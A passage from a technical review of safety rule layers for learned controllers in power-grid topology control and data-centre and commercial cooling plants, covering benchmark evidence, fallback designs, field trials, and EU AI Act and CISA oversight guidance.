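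A rule can also reduce the need for another rule. A controller with a higher activation threshold makes fewer topology changes, so the reversion rule has fewer to undo. The results fit this explanation, since the combined controller used an average of 7 different substation configurations, compared with 27.8 for the baseline.

Under attack, the controllers were so far from completing an episode that a ceiling could not limit their gains. The separate improvements add up to 3.55 percentage points, but the combined controller gained 2.63, about three quarters of the sum. A result for a single rule applies only to the controller and other rules used in that experiment, so engineers should test the complete rule layer and then remove one rule at a time.

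### Why training with a rule can create dependence

A rule changes which situations the controller encounters during training. Write d_R(s) for how often state s occurs when the rules R are active, and ℓ(s) for the cost of the network's mistakes in that state. Training reduces the average cost

Σ_s d_R(s) · ℓ(s).

If the rules keep the system out of a state during training, the network's mistakes in that state do not affect the training result. The network will still produce an action if the system reaches that state later, but training has done nothing to make that action a good one.

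The reversion rule can greatly reduce mistakes without any change to the network. In an invented example, a network makes mistakes in 1% of familiar states and 20% of unfamiliar ones. With the rule, 50 of every 10,000 decisions fall in unfamiliar states, and the network makes about 110 mistakes in total. Without the rule, 3,000 decisions fall in unfamiliar states, and the network makes 670 mistakes.

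Mistakes can then build on each other, because a poor action may lead to an even less familiar state. Van der Sar and colleagues describe this problem in networks that learn by imitation, where a small deviation from the expert takes the network into situations the expert's examples never covered. One remedy is to alternate between the expert and the network during training. A similar remedy for rules would be to switch each rule off in some training episodes, so that the controller gets some practice without it.

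Some of the single-rule experiments clearly show that the networks depended on the rule. For example, networks trained with a revert threshold of 0.90 completed less than half as many episodes after the rule was removed as networks that had never had it. It is plausible but unconfirmed that this happened because they encountered unfamiliar states. The average maximum topology depth was 4.8 without the rule and 5.0 with it, so the networks did not move further from the reference. They may have stayed away from it longer or reached different combinations, but the study does not report either.

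Adding a rule after training is usually safer than removing one, but it does not always help. Automatic reconnection and a higher activation threshold both improved controllers that were already trained, but reversion did not, possibly because reconnection solves a problem completely by itself, while after a reversion the learned controller still has to handle the next overload from a different topology.

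If a simulation check is active during training, the controller could also come to rely on it to repair its proposals. Suppose the network proposes action A, the check replaces it with B, and B relieves the overload. If the training program credits the reward to A, the network learns to propose A more often. The program can avoid this by recording B, the action the grid actually received, or by penalizing A.

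Some designers add the simulation check only after training. In the competition entry that Lehna and colleagues started from, the finished program simulates the neural network's ranked actions one by one, but the network is trained without this step. None of the four studies compares controllers trained behind a simulation check with controllers given the same check after training. The grid evidence on this question therefore comes from rules for thresholds, reconnection and reversion, and may not apply to a filter that checks every action.

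### How much the benchmark results can support

The seed counts in these studies measure different things. Lehna and colleagues used 30 seeds and Hassouna and colleagues used 20, but these seeds vary the test conditions for networks that are already trained. The results show whether a particular network is better than a greedy agent, but not whether a newly trained network would be. The other two studies trained five networks per variant, which accounts for luck in training, though with a very small sample.

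Using many test seeds is still valuable, because a researcher who tested each controller with one seed could have ranked them in the wrong order. In the Lehna study, the original greedy controller averaged ten points less than the improved one, but it scored 47.42 on its best seed, and the improved controller scored 41.80 on its worst.

Van der Sar and colleagues chose the settings for their combined controller by comparing results on the validation scenarios, then scored it on the same scenarios. This favours settings that scored well there by luck. Most of their line-switching variants should perform about equally without an opponent, but their scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points. If 16 equally good variants varied that much, the best would score about three points above the average by chance. Scoring the controller on a separate set of scenarios would remove this advantage.

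The survival figures from Marchesini and colleagues are averages over the last 500 training episodes, so they do not measure how the controllers perform on new scenarios. The scores from Lehna and from Hassouna are better evidence of this because both teams used test scenarios that the competition organisers had kept separate from the training data.

All these grids are also smaller and simpler than real ones. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of grid operators, note that a real transmission system can have hundreds or thousands of buses. The simulated controllers can connect any element to any busbar, which real operators cannot do. The production and consumption data are synthetic, and simulating an opponent that attacks random lines does not replace checking the loss of every component. The reversal between the idle and recovery rules shows that grid size and conditions can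 change which rule is better.

Survival is also an incomplete measure of safety. In the benchmark, a line can be briefly overloaded without affecting survival, but real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, according to Marchesini and colleagues. Counting overloads can change which design looks best. With the combined van der Sar controller, overloads occurred in 0.013% of steps, or about five minutes in 28 days, when the activation threshold was 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 cut this to 0.003% without reducing the number of episodes completed.

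The difference is larger under attack. The combined controller with nine configurations survived 8.65% of steps and spent 1.29% of them in overload. With all 133 configurations, it survived 8.37% of steps and spent 0.69% of them in overload. An operator might reasonably accept the slightly shorter survival in exchange for less time in overload.

The studies also provide little evidence of how often a rule blocks a good action. Van der Sar and colleagues count how often some rules act, but not how often they are right to do so. The clearest evidence comes from Grid2Op's veto on substation commands that would also assign a disconnected line to a busbar. Hassouna and colleagues found that this veto ruled out every topology change at both neighbouring substations, including helpful ones.

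The researchers removed the disconnected lines from the commands and retested the *HUGO* controllers without retraining them. The average score rose by 2.27 points for the controller without target topologies and by 0.55 points for the one with them. For the first controller, the gain from this small correction was about two thirds as large as the gain from switching from hard to soft labels in an ordinary network.

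Researchers could measure how often a rule wrongly blocks an action, because a simulator can replay the same scenario. Each time the rule rejects an action, the simulator could save the state of the grid and run two copies forward for a day, one with the rejected action and one with the rule's choice. The rule's error rate would be the share of these cases in which the rejected action did better. A similar test on accepted actions would measure how often the rule allows a harmful one.

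## Rule layers in operating infrastructure

Researchers can replay a day in a simulator to check whether a rule blocked a good action, but they cannot do this at a working plant. Field reports therefore provide less evidence about individual rules than the grid experiments do, but they cover real equipment, faulty sensors and people who can switch the learned controller off.

Under autonomous control, the program's commands go to the equipment unless a rule or a person stops them. With decision support, the program proposes an action and an operator decides whether to carry it out. The autonomous systems described here run cooling plants, while the transmission grid tools provide decision support.

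### Autonomous control of cooling plants

From 2016, a Google program recommended settings for the cooling equipment in the company's data centres, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the resulting energy savings in those cooling systems at around 40%. Operators then asked for automatic control because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). The program's successor adjusts the equipment directly.

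DeepMind and Google later adapted the method for two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One site was a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes these trials in far more detail than Google has published about its data centres.

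| | Google data centres | Commercial sites |
|---|---|---|
| What the program may change | Fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment | 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of pumps |
| Checks before execution | Operators' limits in the cloud, then limits in the local control system | 59 limits on settings and 24 on predicted measurements, then the building management system |
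| Automatic fallback | After a breach of a safety limit | After a large breach, or if no action passes the limits |
| What takes over | A neutral state, or the on-site rules | The existing hand-written controller |
| Period reported | Nine months | Three months per site |
| Number of takeovers published | None | None |

### Google's two checks

Every five minutes, a Google program running in the cloud reads thousands of sensors in a data centre. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards actions whose predicted effects are uncertain or that break the operators' limits, then sends the best remaining one to the data centre. The local control system checks it again before carrying it out.

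The second check protects against faults that the first one cannot detect, such as an error in the cloud software or an outdated copy of the limits. It does not use the neural networks, so a bad prediction cannot affect its result. Neither check helps if the engineers have set the same limit wrongly in both places.

The automatic fallback starts only after a limit is breached, so the limit has to leave enough time to recover. Operators can also switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. The software makes the transfer gradual to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

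Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began and about 30% below it nine months later. Weather and equipment changes could account for some of the reduction. Comparing the 30% with the earlier 40% doesn't show how much the safety rules reduced the savings, because the two figures may not use the same sites or baseline. Google did accept some loss of savings by confining the program to a narrower operating range than the equipment allows.

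Gamble and Gao state that the system runs safely and dependably. They do not report how many breaches, fallbacks or operator overrides occurred, so outsiders cannot check the claim or calculate a failure rate.

Experts also disagree about whether Google's data-centre system uses reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. This makes little difference to the rule layer, since trained networks guide the choice of commands either way.

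### How the commercial trials filtered actions

The plants in the commercial trials chill water and pump it through the buildings to absorb heat. Before the trials, a hand-written program called the Sequence of Operations controlled which machines ran and at what settings. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over on alternate days.

At each five-minute step, BCOOLER generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the 59 limits on actions. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the 24 limited measurements for each combination. For a measurement with an upper limit u, a combination passes if

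μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is 1. Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.7 passes if the standard deviation is 0.2, because the total is 44.9. With a standard deviation of 0.5 the total is 45.2, and the program discards it. The safety margin therefore grows when the networks disagree.

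From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER usually picks one with low predicted energy use. In 5% of steps, it instead gathers data by trying a promising combination for which the networks' predictions are uncertain. It ran these experiments in occupied buildings, but within the same limits.

The grid controllers check actions with the equations of power flow. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulation of their plants, so they used learned predictions both to choose actions and to check them. A gap in the training data could therefore cause errors in both steps. The data for an early version had such a gap, because the hand-written controller had nearly always used the same settings. The networks ignored the settings and predicted energy use from conditions such as weather and demand. Their average error was still low because the settings in the data rarely varied.

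The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. For example, running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. These tests became the main criterion for deploying a new version. The team also trained the networks only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, although the hand-written controller had produced about ten times as much. This suggests that years of operation under fixed rules can provide little useful training data for a learned controller.

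The engineers used hand-written rules throughout to choose the number of chillers, and let the learned controller handle the other settings. They did this because a chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. Anyone who turned one off had to be sure that the others could meet demand for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers entirely left out the order in which chillers start, because its effects last for weeks.

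### When the rules were too strict

At some steps the 59 action limits contradicted each other, so no action could satisfy them all and the plant returned to the hand-written controller. The engineers then had to work out with Trane and the building managers which limits were necessary. The managers had never had to write down their requirements so exactly, and they found it much easier to recognise a bad situation than to list every one in advance.

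Other limits were too strict without causing an outright conflict. Several times, the engineers saw the hand-written controller take an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its limits had allowed it, so they relaxed those limits. Comparing the two controllers is a practical way to find wrongly blocked actions in a plant where the same day cannot be run twice, although it finds only actions that the hand-written controller takes. Luo and colleagues do not report how many limits they changed.

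After Trane or DeepMind switched BCOOLER off by hand, a Trane operator had to switch it back on, whereas the Simplex designs return control automatically. Waiting for a person avoids rapid switching between the two controllers, but after a false alarm the plant loses the energy savings until somebody responds.

The effect of a temperature limit can depend on where engineers measure. At one plant, a faulty sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading at the shared sensor to its limit of 45°F. This saved energy, and a 45°F cap on the chiller's own setting would have prevented the saving. But if the shared sensor had been faulty instead and had read 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have delivered water that was too warm while satisfying every recorded limit. Engineers would need a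 second, independent sensor to detect that error.

### Energy and safety results of the trials

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the hand-written controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. These figures are more reliable than Google's because the two controllers alternated daily and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand. They also discarded the first two hours after each switch. Trane had improved the hand-written controller before the trials, so an average plant might save more.

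The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment runs near its maximum and the controller has fewer choices. The trials took place between the cool and warm seasons and did not cover a full year. Software fixes during the trials may also have contributed to the improvement over time.

The safety results are less precise. A chart for one site shows that BCOOLER stayed within each of the 24 measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the hand-written controller did. Both broke some limits that proved too tight, so a breach was not necessarily dangerous. But the share of time within a limit does not show how large each breach was or how long it lasted.

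The trials were also too short to estimate well how often rare failures occur. Three months of alternate days give about 45 days of learned control per site. Even if no dangerous event occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as one every 15 days, at 95% confidence. The researchers had no time to remove the rules one by one, so they could not tell which ones were responsible for the good result.

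The 2026 survey still uses these trials as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as two live experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. Luo and colleagues mention a few smaller field tests by other teams, in a single office room, on one floor of an office building, and on the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. Most other research on the subject used only simulation.

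### Decision support for grid operators

*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that grid operators' control rooms now use GridOptions for day-ahead congestion management, and describes it as the first decision support tool for topology changes. Day-ahead planning gives people time to examine the tool's proposals. Relieving an overload within ten minutes is a different task, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

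A newer program was still under evaluation in May 2026. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, describe a recommender that planners at two European transmission operators are testing. It is a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many topologies and keeps the better ones. It searches afresh for each forecast and needs no training, so it is not a learned controller. Its checks would nevertheless suit one:

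1. Before the search, the program removes bus splits and line disconnections that would cut off part of the grid, either immediately or after a listed outage. It also removes configurations that the substation's switches cannot produce.
2. A linear approximation of the power flows tests tens of thousands of topologies per second.
3. A full power flow calculation checks a varied selection of the best ones, including the effects of listed outages.
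4. Operators review the results. They carry out any further studies that are needed, such as of short circuits or dynamic stability.
5. Planners use redispatch to remove the overloads that remain.

The last step explains why the program may recommend a topology that still has overloaded lines. A live controller with no such step after it would need a stricter rule.

The recommender also measures outage risk differently from the N-1 checks in the grid experiments. Those checks minimise the highest loading on any line. The recommender's main measure of congestion adds up the overloads,

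λ_o = Σ_e max(f_e − F_e, 0),

where f_e is the highest flow on line e after any listed outage and F_e is the line's limit. In an invented example, every line has a limit of 100 megawatts. Topology X leaves one line at 120 after the worst outage, and topology Y leaves three lines at 110. A rule based on the highest loading prefers Y, with 1.10 against 1.20. The sum prefers X, with an overload of 20 megawatts against 30. The sum is meant to indicate how much redispatch will be needed, whereas the highest loading is more relevant to whether a line trips.

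Planners receive several options with different amounts of switching. More switching can reduce the need for redispatch, which matters because congestion management in Germany cost €2.9 billion in 2024. But it also moves the grid further from the fully connected state that operators understand well. Westerbeck and colleagues could not estimate the cost of this risk, so they leave the choice to the planners.

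Time is short even in planning. Operators in Germany take about 45 minutes to choose a topology by hand, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30. The program therefore has at most 15 minutes. If it uses all 15, the Belgian planners have less than 15 minutes left for their review, including any study of dynamic stability.

Operators may reject an action for reasons that a power flow calculation does not cover. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes a test of another optimiser with German operators, using hourly data from 71 past days. The operators said that some proposed actions might not be worth the effort, for example because they would have to coordinate with power plant staff. The researchers did not compare the optimiser's proposals with the operators' actual decisions. Such a comparison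 would have been unfair to both, since operators receive better forecasts during the day but must respect constraints that the optimiser omits.

Learned controllers have also appeared in this advisory role, but the published examples are closer to research than to routine operation. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates an assistant similar to the one by Fuxjäger and colleagues, and leaves the final decision to the operator. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) uses the AI4REALNET version of the Learning to Run a Power Network task as its benchmark, and results on a benchmark do not show that a controller has been used in a control room.

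### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's detailed requirements for human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), a proposal for language models that run grid studies on request, states the requirement too broadly when it argues that AI in power grids needs human oversight because of the Act.

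Whether the requirements apply therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed that meaning. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component. A system still counts if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, so developers cannot avoid the requirements simply by calling a controller an optimiser.

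A program that only saves energy in a data centre would probably fall outside the definition if conventional controls prevent any danger when it fails. A learned controller that relieves grid overloads would probably fall inside it, because its failure could contribute to a blackout. Decision support is harder to classify because an operator can reject a bad recommendation before it affects the equipment, but may have little time to notice the mistake.

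Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so autonomous control remains possible.

A learned controller is easier to stop safely in a cooling plant, where the old controller can resume, than on a grid, where doing nothing can end in a blackout. A stop button for a learned grid controller would have to transfer control to operators or to a fallback that can still relieve overloads.

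Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but does not require a particular fallback or proof that the fallback works. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning in operation to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs distort later inputs. A design like BCOOLER, which retrained daily on data from its own decisions, could develop this problem.

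None of these duties applies yet to the systems in Annex III, which include AI in critical infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus moved the start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date for high-risk AI built into products under EU safety legislation as 2 August 2028.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

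Cybersecurity agencies give more specific advice about fallback. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, together representing seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that control physical equipment. The document is non-binding advice to infrastructure owners. The table compares some of its recommendations with the commercial cooling trials, which took place years earlier.

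| Recommendation | Practice in the cooling trials |
|---|---|
| Be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control | The hand-written controller takes over |
| Set thresholds for leaving AI control | Fallback after a breach beyond a set tolerance |
| Test away from production equipment first | Tests of the networks' predictions, but no accurate plant simulation |
| Limit active control without a human in the loop | The program acts every five minutes, and people can stop it |
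| Avoid giving AI persistent access to the control network | An external program sends settings to the building management system |

The trials follow the recommendations on fallback closely but conflict with the last two. Autonomous control makes some of this conflict unavoidable. An advisory system can work with data sent out of the plant, but a controller in the cloud must also send commands back in, which gives an attacker another possible route to the equipment. Running the controller on site would shorten that route, but the controller would still need access to the machines.

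CISA and its partners urge caution with active control because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They suggest adding points at which a person must intervene, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold. A grid operator could let a learned controller make small changes on its own and require approval for a second bus split. The automatic fallback would still have to handle emergencies that leave no time for approval.

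The guidance also advises owners to maintain a "known good state" to help staff recognise when they need to repair a system or restore it from a backup. This is different from a grid's reference topology. Restoring software does not move switches, so if a grid's controller is compromised, operators might need to both restore the software and return the grid to its reference topology.

Falling back to manual control works only if staff still know how to operate the plant. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode this skill, and they recommend that owners' emergency procedures include ways to bypass or replace a failed AI system. Regular periods without the learned controller would give staff practice. Similarly, the conventional controller ran the plant every other day in the cooling trials, which showed that it still could.

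Owners should also log the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under a separate identity, and learn how often the AI produces false alarms or misses real problems. If the log also recorded each fallback and its cause, engineers could calculate the intervention rates missing from both cooling reports.
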